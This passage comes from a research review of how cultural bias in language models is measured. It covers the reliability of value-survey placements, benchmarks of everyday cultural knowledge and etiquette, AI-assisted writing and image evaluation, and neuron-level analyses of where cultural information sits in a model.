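Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of the model's answers across the ten seeds, and σ_prompt is the standard deviation across the 30 wordings. σ_culture is the standard deviation of the twelve models' average answers to that question. If the ratio is above 1, the noise in one model's answers is greater than the usual difference between models. For example, if σ_seed is 0.4, σ_prompt is 0.9 and σ_culture is 1.0, the ratio is (0.4 + 0.9) / 1.0 = 1.3, so the question fails for that model.

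Three of the 120 model-question pairs have no ratio because of refusals. Of the other 117, 49 (42 percent) failed, and 14 had a ratio above 2. The abortion question was the noisiest, with a median ratio of 1.38. The table gives each model's average position under the neutral tone, where higher numbers mean more self-expression and more secular values.

| Model | Self-expression | Secular | Median ratio | Questions that failed |
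|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 1.14 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 0.00 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.88 | 2.11 | 1.10 | 5 of 10 |
| Phi3-Mini | 3.00 | −1.16 | 0.99 | 5 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 0.71 | 4 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.72 | 3.77 | 1.54 | 7 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.38 | −0.60 | 0.25 | 2 of 10 |
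| Yi-6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 1.65 | 9 of 10 |
| Llama3.1-8B | none | none | 1.34 | 4 of 8 |
| AceGPT-7B | none | none | 0.93 | 4 of 9 |

Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units on the map. Tao and colleagues had placed GPT-4o 0.20 units from Finland, so a shift of 2.41 makes it impossible to tell which country Mistral-7B most resembles. Qwen2.5-3B never moved more than 0.11 units.

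A larger model was not always steadier. GPT-4o failed on six questions and GPT-4o-mini on two, although both come from the same family and answered under the same conditions. Their positions were also about 3 units apart. A model can also be unsteady on a question with a low ratio. When asked how justifiable homosexuality is, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its first under 25 of 29 rewordings. The standard deviation was 1.23 on a ten-point scale, so most of these changes were probably small.

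### When a model refuses

Llama3.1-8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 instructions. AceGPT-7B, a model for Arabic speakers, refused the one on national pride. The map requires an answer to all ten questions, so neither model can be placed on it. Counting a refusal as zero variation would make a model that never answers look perfectly reliable, so Nguyen and Ahmad left these model-question pairs out when scoring reliability.

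They attribute the missing answers to safety training, which discourages models from giving opinions on contested topics. Those topics also best separate cultures on the map, so the missing answers matter more than random gaps would. The question about national pride may go unanswered for a simpler reason, though. It asks how proud respondents are of their nationality, and a model doesn't have one.

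Rewording a question to avoid refusals can also change how noisy it appears. AceGPT-7B sometimes refused to say how important God was in its life, so Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" instead. With that wording, the question's median ratio was 1.45, the highest of the ten. When they restored the survey's wording, the ratio fell to 0.95, and abortion became the noisiest question.

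### Weaknesses of the ratio

The ratio adds two standard deviations, which overstates the noise if the two sources are independent. In that case their variances add, as *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains, so the combined noise is the square root of the sum of the squared standard deviations. In the invented example, the combined noise is √(0.4² + 0.9²), or 0.98, and the question passes. Nguyen and Ahmad chose the simple sum as a cautious upper limit. Recalculating from their rounded figures with the square root still gives about 37 failures (32 percent), compared with 49 (42 percent) using the sum.

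The denominator, σ_culture, is a bigger problem because it measures the spread between twelve models, not between human cultures. If all twelve gave nearly the same answer, σ_culture would be close to zero, and even a little noise would produce a failure. Adding one model with unusual answers would increase the spread and make the others look more reliable. The ratio can help show whether a survey separates these particular models from each other. Researchers would need to compare the noise with the spread between countries to find out whether the survey can distinguish a Finnish position from a Jordanian one.

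The measurements also miss some of the seed noise. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a σ_seed of zero on every question because Anthropic's interface offers no seed setting and Nguyen and Ahmad ran the model at deterministic settings. They say seed noise is understated for the OpenAI models as well. The true ratios for these commercial models could therefore be higher.

Nine of the twelve models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the two from OpenAI date from 2024. The nine small models had a median ratio of 1.05, compared with 0.46 for the three commercial ones. The 42 percent failure rate probably doesn't describe the leading models of late 2026, but a reliable estimate for those would require running the same test on them.

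### Why the tilt survives

All ten models with a position fell on the self-expression side of the map, as the GPT models had in the study by Tao and colleagues, and their average horizontal position was 2.97. If each model's horizontal position had a random error of 2.41 units, the largest shift that Nguyen and Ahmad found from tone, the error in the average would be about 2.41 / √10, or 0.76, because random errors largely cancel out across models. That is too small to move the average to the other side, but a single model's position would still have the full error of 2.41 units.

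Averaging only removes errors that differ from model to model. All the questions were in English, and if English pushes every model toward self-expression, averaging won't remove that effect. The models are also not independent, since three are versions of Qwen2.5. But Sukiennik and colleagues also found a Western leaning with a different questionnaire, where models matched the United States best on Hofstede's dimensions. The general tilt is therefore much better supported than any one model's position. The ten models agreed less on the secular axis, where their positions ranged from −1.72 to 3.96.

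The cause of the tilt is less clear. Nguyen and Ahmad see AceGPT-7B as a challenge to the idea that training text causes the tilt, because a model trained on Arabic should then have moved toward Arab countries. But the model landed near East Asia and Eastern Europe only after its missing answer was filled in with the middle of the scale, and they don't treat this as a real position. The result is therefore not evidence for or against the idea.

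Comparisons between models can also be more reliable than the scores themselves. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models short scenarios with two acceptable choices instead of survey questions. The models chose the more emancipative or secular option 80 percent of the time when judging someone else's behavior, but only 57 percent when acting on a user's behalf. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still ranked first or second in every role. Rankings in the middle were less stable, and one model moved from 19th place to 4th. The researchers didn't vary the wording of the prompts, and they kept the options in a fixed order, usually with the emancipative or secular choice second. A model that tended to choose the second option would therefore have seemed more emancipative or secular than it was.

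### Consistent answers without consistent values

GPT-4o-mini's median ratio of zero doesn't mean that the survey measured its values. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, show how a model can seem to have a stable character when it doesn't. They gave 56 models a personality questionnaire that includes opposite statements, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". People who agree strongly with one tend to disagree with the other, but models that agreed more with one also tended to agree more with the other. This suggests that the models favored one end of the scale whatever the statement was. This tendency accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models, but only 9 to 16 percent between people. It was weaker in more capable models but didn't disappear.

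Meyer and colleagues tested personality and attitudes to risk, not cultural values, so their percentages may not apply to the map, but the same tendency could still affect it. A model that tends to pick high numbers would appear accepting of homosexuality and abortion and also very religious, because 10 is the top of the scale for all three questions. The map doesn't include reversed versions of its questions, which could reveal this.

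Another check is whether a model's answers correlate with each other as people's do. Libovický compared these correlations across 143 questions. The Mistral setup that came closest to average American answers had correlations 1.62 away from the American ones, while human populations differed from each other by 0.64 to 0.95. The model could match the average answers without reproducing the correlations between them.

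### What a survey test should report

Reliability checks are still rare. Didenko and colleagues reviewed 14 tools for measuring models' values and found that only three reported a statistic on whether their results were repeatable.

A sound test should vary the wording and the order of the options, and give a range around each position. Repeating one prompt many times is a poor substitute, as a formula for the error in an average answer shows:

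error² = σ_prompt² / n + σ_seed² / (n · r)

Here *n* is the number of wordings and *r* is the number of runs of each. With the invented values of 0.9 for wording and 0.4 for seeds, 30 runs of a single wording leave an error of 0.90, while one run of each of 30 wordings reduces it to 0.18. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) uses a fuller version of this reasoning, called generalizability theory, to plan studies. Repeated runs still help estimate the spread of a model's answers, and Libovický recommends at least 100. *QSTN* (2025) describes software that automatically reverses options and paraphrases questions, so these checks need not take much work.

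Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their methods before seeing any results, as many social scientists do, so that they can't pick the prompt that gives the most striking answer. The plan should cover the tone of the instructions, the temperature and whether there is a neutral option. Researchers should report the exact model version and the number of refusals on each question. They should also report the distances between real countries, so that readers can judge whether a gap between a model and a country is large.

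Nguyen and Ahmad also recommend excluding questions with a ratio above 1 from any cultural interpretation. In their data, this would remove a median of four questions per model, and the questions removed would differ between models. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would then have positions based on different questions, and neither would be comparable with countries whose positions still used all ten. It seems better to keep every question, show how noisy each one is, and widen the range around the model's position to reflect that noise.

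## How is cultural bias found in the text and images that models produce?

Surveys record which opinions a model picks from a list, but people mostly ask models to write, answer questions and make pictures. Cultural bias in that output is harder to score than survey answers because most requests have many acceptable results. Some researchers change one cultural detail in a text and check what else changes, or ask models about everyday life in particular countries. Others study what happens when people write with a model or look at its pictures.

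### Swapping names, foods and places

In entity substitution, a researcher replaces a name, dish or place from one culture with one from another and keeps the rest of the sentence fixed. Any consistent change in the model's behavior should then come from the swap. In *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) did this in Arabic with 16 models, including GPT-4. They collected 20,368 items of eight types, such as names, foods, drinks and cities, each associated with Arab or Western culture. They also took 628 sentences from posts on X and blanked out the original item. In 250 of these, the rest of the sentence indicates that the missing item should be Arab. For example, one writer praises their own Arab cooking and then names the dish they made that day.

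To score a model on one sentence, Naous and colleagues compared every Western item with every Arab item of the same type:

CBS = (1 / (N · M)) Σ Σ [P(Western item j) > P(Arab item i)]

CBS is the cultural bias score, N and M are the numbers of Arab and Western items, and P is the probability the model assigns to an item filling the blank. The bracket equals 1 if the comparison is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.04 and 0.01 to the Arab dishes kabsa and maqluba, and 0.03 and 0.005 to the Western dishes pizza and lasagna. The Western dish is more probable in only one of the four comparisons (pizza against maqluba), so the score is 25 percent.

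When the sentence calls for an Arab item, a good model should score close to zero. The models averaged roughly 40 to 60 percent, about the same as on sentences with no cultural clue. A model would score around 50 percent if culture made no difference to its choices, so the result mainly shows that the models failed to use the clue, though Naous and colleagues call it a preference for Western items. The GPT-type models were also given only the text before the blank, so they couldn't use any clue that came after it. Putting a few Arab examples before the sentence lowered most models' scores, while adding a marker for "Arab" had little effect.

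The stories models wrote are clearer evidence of stereotyping. Naous and colleagues asked models for stories in Arabic about characters with Arab or Western names. The word "poor" appeared more often in stories about Arab characters and "wealthy" in stories about Western ones, and many Arab characters came from "a poor and modest family". The analysis counted only adjectives, so it can't show how the plots differed.

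Most of the models were also better at recognizing Western names and places in a sentence than Arab ones, with gaps of up to 20 points out of 100 for places. Part of this kind of gap comes from the Arabic language. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025) tested 58,086 items in Arabic and English and found that the gap between Arab and Western items was smaller in English. In Arabic, the models struggled with common items that have more than one meaning. For instance, the name Karim also means "generous", and Arabic has no capital letters to mark it as a name. A model can therefore do worse on Arab items without having learned anything negative about Arabs.

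### Questions about everyday life

*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests everyday knowledge that people rarely write down. Native speakers wrote 500 question templates about food, sports, family, education, holidays and work, including one about common snacks for preschool children. Five people from each of 16 countries and regions then answered each question. The benchmark has 15,000 short-answer questions and about 37,600 multiple-choice ones, in which the wrong options are answers from other countries. A short answer counts as correct if any of the local people gave it. In 2024, models averaged 79 percent on English questions about the United States and 12 percent on Amharic questions about Ethiopia.

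*SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent scores, from a competition that added 17 more pairs of languages and cultures. With only a simple prompt, GPT-4.1 scored about 93 percent on the new multiple-choice questions but 59.5 percent on the short answers. The top-ranked short-answer system tied that score, even though it used the newer GPT-5.2 and looked up documents about each region.

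The scores behind these averages vary widely by place. GPT-4.1's short answers scored 85 percent for Singapore in English and 31 percent for Morocco in Arabic. Asking about Morocco in English raised its score to 43 percent, while asking about France in English instead of French lowered France's score from 79 to 67 percent. The low Moroccan score is therefore partly due to language. The scoring method also contributes, because a program accepts only answers that match a local person's words, apart from small differences such as word endings. When one team had people grade its Persian answers, the score was 18 points higher.

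Scores on the original questions are no longer trustworthy. The system that tied with GPT-4.1 on the new questions scored 100 percent on the original ones about China in Chinese and 97.8 percent on those about Ethiopia in Amharic. Ousidhoum and colleagues find it plausible that developers trained Gemini and GPT-5 on the published benchmark. The system's document search might also have found the answers.

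Another weakness of the multiple-choice format is that models can sometimes answer from keywords alone. If a question about Ethiopia has one Ethiopian-sounding option and three from elsewhere, a model can choose correctly without knowing what Ethiopians do. *The GaoYao Benchmark* (2026) reports that on the original BLEnD options, the small model Qwen3-8B scored 78 percent and the much larger Qwen3-235B scored 73 percent. When GaoYao's developers rewrote the questions and added more plausible wrong options, the small model fell to 57 percent and the large one only to 68, probably because the small model had been picking up on keywords.

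### Stories about etiquette

*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can apply a social norm. The researchers built 2,633 short stories from etiquette rules for 75 countries. In one, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed it, and the model has to judge whether this was acceptable. According to the benchmark, it was not acceptable in Egypt, where leaving a little food shows appreciation and signifies abundance. The story doesn't mention Egypt. The researchers gave the model separate context, which was either the exact rule, the country alone, or the country with a general value such as respect for the host's effort.

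Even when given the rule, the best models scored below 82 percent, compared with 95.6 percent for people. When given only the country and the value, the models scored below 60 percent and people scored above 90 percent. The human scores come from a few graduate students, and the one above 90 percent covers only India, China and South Korea.

Some of the models' errors may have little to do with etiquette. In a story set in Mexico, Alex offers part of his lunch to a friend who arrives unexpectedly. The correct label is "neutral" because the story's rule is about complimenting food, so a model that answers that sharing was acceptable is marked wrong. The two students who were shown the rule with each story labeled 98 percent of the neutral ones correctly, so people could learn the test's labeling convention.

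The rules also come from the Cultural Atlas, which Australian organizations created to teach the Australian public about other cultures. Community members and researchers checked it, but it is still a guide for outsiders. An Egyptian might know the custom about leaving food and also know which friends they can ignore it with.

NormAd's scores are from 2024, but newer models still have trouble with norms. On the *CultureForest* benchmark (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 92 percent on easy questions about norms, 53 percent on medium ones and 51 percent on hard ones. Models also struggle to estimate how norms have changed. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 got the direction of change right in 50 percent of 120 scenarios and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 65 percent. Always guessing that people had become more permissive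 would have been right in 56 percent.

### Do these tests measure culture?

Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, argue that most cultural test sets miss what people see as their own culture. BLEnD uses mostly the same questions for every country, which they say imposes an outside view and leads to odd questions, such as one about the main Thanksgiving dish in China. Questions about what people usually do may have several reasonable answers and invite clichés. Test sets about history, art and geography avoid this problem, but their answers are widely available online, so these tests barely distinguish between models. Naming the country in the question also gives the model a clue that real users seldom provide.

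As an alternative, nine Portuguese undergraduates wrote questions following a set of guidelines, and a separate team checked them. The resulting test, Tuguesice-PT, has 327 questions about Portugal that never mention Portugal, such as what year the republican revolution took place. The researchers compared it with BLEnD-PT, a set of 232 questions they translated and adapted from BLEnD. They ran each test twice, once with the questions alone and once with an instruction to assume a Portuguese cultural context. Gervásio is a version of Llama with further training for European Portuguese.

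| Model | Tuguesice-PT, question alone | Tuguesice-PT, told to assume Portugal | BLEnD-PT, question alone | BLEnD-PT, told to assume Portugal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.8% | 77.7% | 55.2% | 54.7% |
| Gervásio 70B | 39.8% | 60.9% | 51.7% | 53.5% |
| Llama 70B | 25.7% | 63.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| Gervásio 8B | 11.3% | 38.5% | 41.8% | 42.7% |
| Llama 8B | 9.8% | 40.4% | 40.5% | 44.0% |

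When given the question alone, the large Gervásio and the large Llama score 14 points apart on Tuguesice-PT but less than 2 points apart on BLEnD-PT. Branco and colleagues conclude that their guidelines are better at identifying models specialized for a culture. The small models, though, score about 1.5 points apart on Tuguesice-PT and 1.3 on BLEnD-PT, so Tuguesice-PT hardly improves on BLEnD-PT at telling them apart.

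The low scores on Tuguesice-PT are partly a result of how its questions were chosen. One guideline for the question writers was to prefer questions that ChatGPT and similar models get wrong. Its example of a bad question is which athlete was known as the "black panther". The answer is the footballer Eusébio, one of the most famous people in Portuguese sport. The guideline excludes a central piece of the culture because chatbots can already answer questions about it, yet the researchers treat the low scores as a sign that the test is challenging. It may also favor Gervásio, since it selects questions that general-purpose models get wrong.

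When the researchers instructed the models to assume Portugal, both Llama models scored slightly higher than the Gervásio models based on them. This suggests that the 14-point gap arose because the extra training made Gervásio more likely to treat a question in Portuguese as being about Portugal, not because it added knowledge of the country. Gemini gave more than twice as many correct answers with the instruction as it did when the country wasn't mentioned.

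Assuming another country may not always be a mistake. Most Portuguese speakers are Brazilian, and another guideline favors questions whose answers differ between Portuguese-speaking countries. If someone asks in Portuguese when the current democracy began, a Brazilian answer is reasonable unless the wording is clearly European. The guidelines also require that a correct answer not depend on context missing from the question, but here it depends on the country. Asking the user which country they mean would often be the best reply, but the scoring would count it as wrong.

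The critique of existing tests is better supported than the proposed replacement. The high multiple-choice scores on BLEnD, and the small model's lead over a large one, support the complaint that some formats no longer separate models well. *PUMA* (2026), a Polish benchmark that uses images and documents, supports the complaint about history and art. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 62 on images about Polish history and culture but only 36 on contemporary life, and the newer Claude Fable 5 scored 76 and 62. But BLEnD's short-answer questions still show large differences between countries, and people could mark a question as not applicable to their culture. Many questions in Tuguesice-PT are also about ordinary historical facts, such as who the first king was.

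Branco and colleagues also reject comparisons with value surveys. They argue that grouping survey answers by education or class misses culture, since Portuguese people enjoy fado music whatever their education. The example does show that surveys leave out much of what people see as their culture. But people in a country can share a taste in music and still disagree about abortion, and which way a chatbot leans on abortion matters to people who ask it for advice. Branco and colleagues also object that this approach implies a model can fit only one culture, but country prompting made the same GPT model give different answers for different countries.

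The gap between the two runs in Tuguesice-PT is useful because it separates a model's knowledge of a culture from the culture it defaults to when none is specified. Few other tests do this.

### Writing with a model's suggestions

A model's default culture can affect what people write. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short texts in English. Three were about a favorite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. About half of the participants (36 Indians and 29 Americans) saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, like the autocomplete in an email program.

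GPT-4o's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and its first festival suggestion was always Christmas. For public figures, its first suggestion was almost always someone Western and never matched the person an Indian participant ended up writing about. It adapted once the text gave an Indian context. Like Gemini on the Portuguese questions, GPT-4o had relevant knowledge but didn't use it by default.

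Agarwal and colleagues turned each essay into a list of numbers that represents its content and wording, and compared the lists. The average similarity between an Indian and an American essay on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, where 1 means identical. Suggestions made Indian essays more similar to unaided American ones by 0.22 standard deviations, but made American essays more similar to unaided Indian ones by only 0.12.

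The researchers also trained a program to guess whether the writer was Indian or American. Its accuracy fell from 90.6 to 83.5 percent when people wrote with suggestions. For the emails alone, it fell from 82.9 to 60 percent. A request for leave need not mention any food or festival, so the suggestions probably changed how people wrote. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the drop in accuracy, since a grammar checker found that errors fell no more for Indians than for Americans.

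The reported significance levels overstate how certain the results are. The similarity test treats thousands of pairs of essays as independent, although the same 118 people wrote them all. Suggestions also made essays more alike within each country, so part of the convergence is a general loss of variety. Suggestions had little effect on what people chose to write about. No Indian participant named sushi as a favorite food without suggestions, and three of 36 did with them. The share who wrote about Christmas rose only from 12.5 to 13.9 percent.

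Agarwal and colleagues also report that Americans benefited more, but this was true only for words per second per accepted suggestion. Writing time fell by 35 percent for Indians and 30 percent for Americans, and the difference between the two reductions was not significant. Indians accepted 25 percent of suggestions, compared with 19 percent for Americans, and edited them in slightly more of their texts. This fits the idea that the suggestions suited Indians less well, but they may also have found autocomplete more useful in a second language. The experiment used one model from 2024, and its Indian participants worked on an international platform, so they may know American culture better than most Indians do.

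### Who judges the pictures?

CUBE, a benchmark that Nithish Kannen and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests how image models depict cultural artifacts. *Culture-TRIP* (2025) describes it as covering three categories in eight countries, and *Evaluation of Cultural Competence of Vision-Language Models* (2025) lists the categories as cuisine, landmarks and art. CUBE measures cultural awareness and diversity. A test of this kind might ask for a picture of biryani and check that the dish is recognizable, then ask for Indian food in general and count the different dishes that appear. As *When Cultures Meet* (2025) points out, CUBE considers only one culture per image, so it doesn't cover a scene such as a wedding between families from two countries.

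A computer can do some of this judging. *Where Culture Fades* (2025) used Qwen3-VL and Gemini 2.5 Flash to give each generated image one of 15 language or region labels, or "unrecognisable". In a pilot study, the models' labels closely matched those of human annotators. This makes it easier to score thousands of images and to repeat the test whenever a new image model comes out.

Stereotypes make a picture easier to label. A Mexican man in a sombrero would probably get the correct label, while a Mexican man in jeans at a bus stop might count as unrecognizable. An image model could therefore raise its score by adding more sombreros. Human annotators who choose from the same labels would favor the same pictures, so their agreement with the program doesn't solve this problem. The judging models also have limited knowledge. In *CulturalMenuBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about food that uses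 images, GPT-5 scored 57.1 percent at its high reasoning setting, where guessing would score 25 percent. Its wrong answers came from a related cuisine no more often than chance would predict.

Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *AI's Regimes of Representation*, instead asked people from South Asia to discuss generated images of their own cultures. According to Agarwal and colleagues' summary, the study found that the models could not produce some cultural artifacts, defaulted to dominant groups, and repeated familiar tropes. An artifact test can detect the first failure, but the other two are much harder to detect this way because each image may be accurate when judged by itself.

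Suppose an image model draws a Hindu wedding in northern India whenever someone asks for a South Asian wedding. Even if the clothes and ceremony were perfect and an automatic judge labeled every picture correctly, a Muslim from Bangladesh would notice that weddings like theirs never appear. Participants in the study by Qadri and colleagues connected generated images with ways society already marginalized them. The researchers describe the result as an "outsiders gaze", shaped by inequalities within South Asia as well as between South Asia and the West. A score that only compares Western and non-Western content would miss the inequalities within the region.

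*The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025), by the same group, develops this into a general method. A thin evaluation checks what is physically visible, such as whether a building or garment is present. In a thick evaluation, community members say what the picture means to them and discuss what would count as an appropriate representation. A program may classify a run-down street as a realistic detail, but someone who has seen their city shown that way all their life may find it insulting. The terms come from the distinction between thin and thick description in anthropology.

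Thick evaluation also has drawbacks. Discussions are too slow to repeat for every new model, and their results are hard to turn into a number for comparing models. A film student in Lahore and a farmer in rural Punjab may object to different pictures, so someone has to decide who represents the community. Automatic scoring is better for checking whether a model can draw biryani at all, but there seems to be no good substitute for asking the people shown whether the model's pictures of a place are demeaning or leave people out.

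### Correct facts from an outsider's viewpoint

Text can also be accurate but written from an outsider's viewpoint. Agarwal and colleagues compare two Indian participants' essays about Diwali. The one written without suggestions describes worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, setting off firecrackers and lighting earthen lamps. The one written with suggestions also mentions lamps and fireworks, but it calls Diwali the biggest festival in India, refers to "traditional Indian breakfast items" and ends with happiness and warmth. Either writer could correctly answer a BLEnD-style question about what people light at Diwali. But people in India don't usually describe their breakfast to each other as traditional and Indian, so that phrase is written for someone who has never been there.

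Two selected essays by different people are weak evidence, but a larger test found a similar pattern. *InsideOut* (Wan, Chen and Chang, 2025) used 4,000 prompts asking models to write interviews between a reporter and a local person in ten countries. Another model, o4-mini, classified each reporter as an insider or an outsider. It classified GPT-4o's reporter as an outsider in 6.5 percent of the American interviews. The average for the other countries was 58 percent, ranging from 42 percent for China to 73 percent for Papua New Guinea. The American interviews featured words such as "inclusion" and "individualism", while the Chinese ones featured "piety" and "lantern".

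A reporter may reasonably ask an outsider's questions, such as asking someone to explain a ceremony to readers who don't know it. The evidence of bias is that the models wrote such questions much less often for the United States, where local customs also need explaining to most of the world. The five models were GPT-4o and four small open ones, all now outdated. The result also depends on how o4-mini identified an outsider's perspective, although the researchers chose that model for its agreement with two human annotators.

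This is probably because a model learns facts about a culture together with the way people write about them. Much of the English text about Diwali explains the festival to readers who don't celebrate it, while much of the text about Thanksgiving is written for readers who do. If so, the sentence a model is most likely to produce about Diwali is accurate but written for outsiders. More text of the same kind would add facts without changing the viewpoint. Text in the local language may not help much either if it is mostly about other places. Naous and colleagues found that Arabic Wikipedia was the most Western-centered of six Arabic text collections, largely because so many of its articles discuss Western topics.

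More detailed grading doesn't reveal a model's viewpoint if the questions only ask for facts. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), human graders scored 1,415 open-ended answers about the Igbo people of Nigeria, with separate scores for accuracy and cultural richness. The two scores were nearly the same, because each question was about one specific thing and an elaborate answer about the wrong thing received little credit. An answer to "What do people light at Diwali?" has almost no room to show a viewpoint, whereas a description of the evening can show one through what it mentions, what it explains and which readers it is written for.

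## Which parts of a language model carry cultural information?

A language model may get a cultural question wrong because it lacks the knowledge or because it has the knowledge but doesn't use it. The wrong answer looks the same in both cases, but a model that lacks the knowledge needs more training on the culture, while one that doesn't use it may only need a better prompt. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of unused knowledge. GPT-4o answers "orange" when asked in Japanese what color a pumpkin is, but "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan, where most are green.

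Here a second prompt was enough to reveal the knowledge. If that prompt had failed, the cause would still be unclear, because another wording might have worked. To investigate further, researchers examine the model's activations and test what happens when they switch off parts of a layer or copy activations from one prompt into another.

### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

Veselovsky and colleagues measured how much models depend on being told the user's country. Each question had two options, one American and one from a place where people speak Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali. For example, they asked which name is common "here", George or Sergey, first in English after a sentence such as "I live in Russia", and then in Russian with no country named. Across seven models, the share of local answers was usually more than 10 percentage points higher when the prompt named the country.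 The gap was 35 points for Gemma 2 9B, 22 for the larger Gemma 2 27B, and 68 for Aya 8B in Bengali.

The two prompts differ in language and in whether they name the country, so part of Aya's gap may come from weak Bengali. But adding a single local word before the question, such as the name of a dish or a currency, greatly reduced the gap in every model and language, so language skill can't be the whole explanation.

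Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, looked for unused knowledge in 18 open models. They used 270 entries from ten mythologies, such as each one's sun god and supreme sky god. They gave the models sentences of the form "Zeus embodies the role of the supreme sky god" and trained a probe, a small classifier, to identify the mythology from a model's activations for the name. On average, the probe was right 79 percent of the time. The models picked the right name from ten options 67 percent of the time, but wrote it without options only 26 percent of the time.

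The evidence doesn't fully support Chelombitko and colleagues' conclusion that the models represent the cultural differences but lose them when generating an answer. The probe and the multiple-choice test both supply the name, while the open question asks the model to produce it, and many people who would recognize Ukko as a Finnish god couldn't recall his name. A classifier that saw only the letters of the names already reached 60 percent. When a model got all five wordings of a question wrong, its answers began with the same word only 1.1 percent of the time, which looks more like guessing than like repeatedly naming one famous god instead of the right one. The answer key is also debatable in places. For example, it gives Thor as the Norse sky god, although the researchers note that Odin is the chief one.

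### Counting how often a neuron fires

Each layer of a language model contains a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which computes thousands of separate numbers for every token. Each of these numbers is the activation of one neuron. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, say that a neuron fires on a token when its activation is above zero. They search for culture neurons in five steps:

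1. Run texts from each culture through the model and record p(m), the share of tokens from culture *m* on which the neuron fires.
2. Normalize the rates so that they add up to 1: q(m) = p(m) / Σ p(k), where the sum runs over all the cultures.
3. Compute the entropy, H = −Σ q(m) ln q(m), which is low when the firing is concentrated on one culture.
4. Keep the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy.
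5. Find language neurons in the same way, using Wikipedia articles in each language, and remove from each culture's set the neurons that are specific to its language.

Suppose a neuron fires on 80 percent of the tokens from one culture and on 5 percent of those from each of three others. Dividing each rate by their sum, 0.95, gives normalized values of 0.842 for the first culture and 0.0526 for each of the others. The entropy is about 0.145 + 3 × 0.155, or 0.61. A neuron that fired equally often on all four cultures would have an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39. Normalizing removes information about how often a neuron fires overall, so rates a hundred times lower would also give 0.61. For language neurons, the method therefore also requires a minimum firing rate in at least one language.

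The cultural texts came from MUREL, a collection of 85.2 million tokens that Namazifard and Galke compiled from 69 datasets. It includes proverbs, poetry, and survey answers rewritten as statements, and covers six cultures, each paired with a language: English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. Namazifard and Galke tested Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B, and found between 1,004 (Qwen) and 7,373 (Gemma) culture neurons, mostly in the upper layers. On average, 56.7 percent of the culture neurons remained after step 5, and they call these "pure" culture neurons.

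They then set groups of neurons to zero (ablation) and measured perplexity on new texts. Perplexity rises when a model gives lower probabilities to the words that come next. Switching off a culture's neurons raised perplexity on that culture's texts and had little effect on the others, while switching off the same number of random neurons had almost no effect. In Llama 3.1, switching off the pure neurons alone caused about 76 percent of the increase in perplexity.

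The method separates culture from language less cleanly than these figures suggest. Because each culture in MUREL has its own language, a neuron that responds to Danish words will also seem to respond to Danish culture. Step 5 removes such a neuron only if it is among the most language-specific 1 percent on Wikipedia, so one that just misses this cutoff counts as purely cultural. Wikipedia is also written in a different style from proverbs and poems, so some "pure" neurons may respond to informal or literary Danish. Namazifard and Galke also report that no pure neuron was shared by all six cultures, but the method almost guarantees this result, because a neuron that fires on every culture has high entropy and step 4 discards it.

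### Measuring a neuron's effect on the answer

Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, object that culture, unlike language, does not show in every word. In a Persian text about Nowruz, the Iranian new year, nearly every word shows that the language is Persian, but only a few concern the holiday. A neuron that responded to Nowruz would therefore have a much lower firing rate than one that responded to Persian. Firing rates also count all negative activations as not firing, although these can carry information too.

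Yamamoto and colleagues instead estimated how much each neuron contributes to a correct answer:

score = n · ∂P/∂n

Here *n* is the neuron's activation, *P* is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, and ∂P/∂n is how fast *P* changes as *n* changes. If *n* is 2 and the rate of change is 0.03, the score is 0.06, so switching the neuron off should lower the probability by about 6 percentage points. This is an approximation because the rate may change as *n* falls to zero. The method is fast because a single calculation scores every neuron, while switching them off one at a time would take hundreds of thousands of runs. A neuron's score for a question is its highest score on any token, so a neuron that matters for only one token can still rank high.

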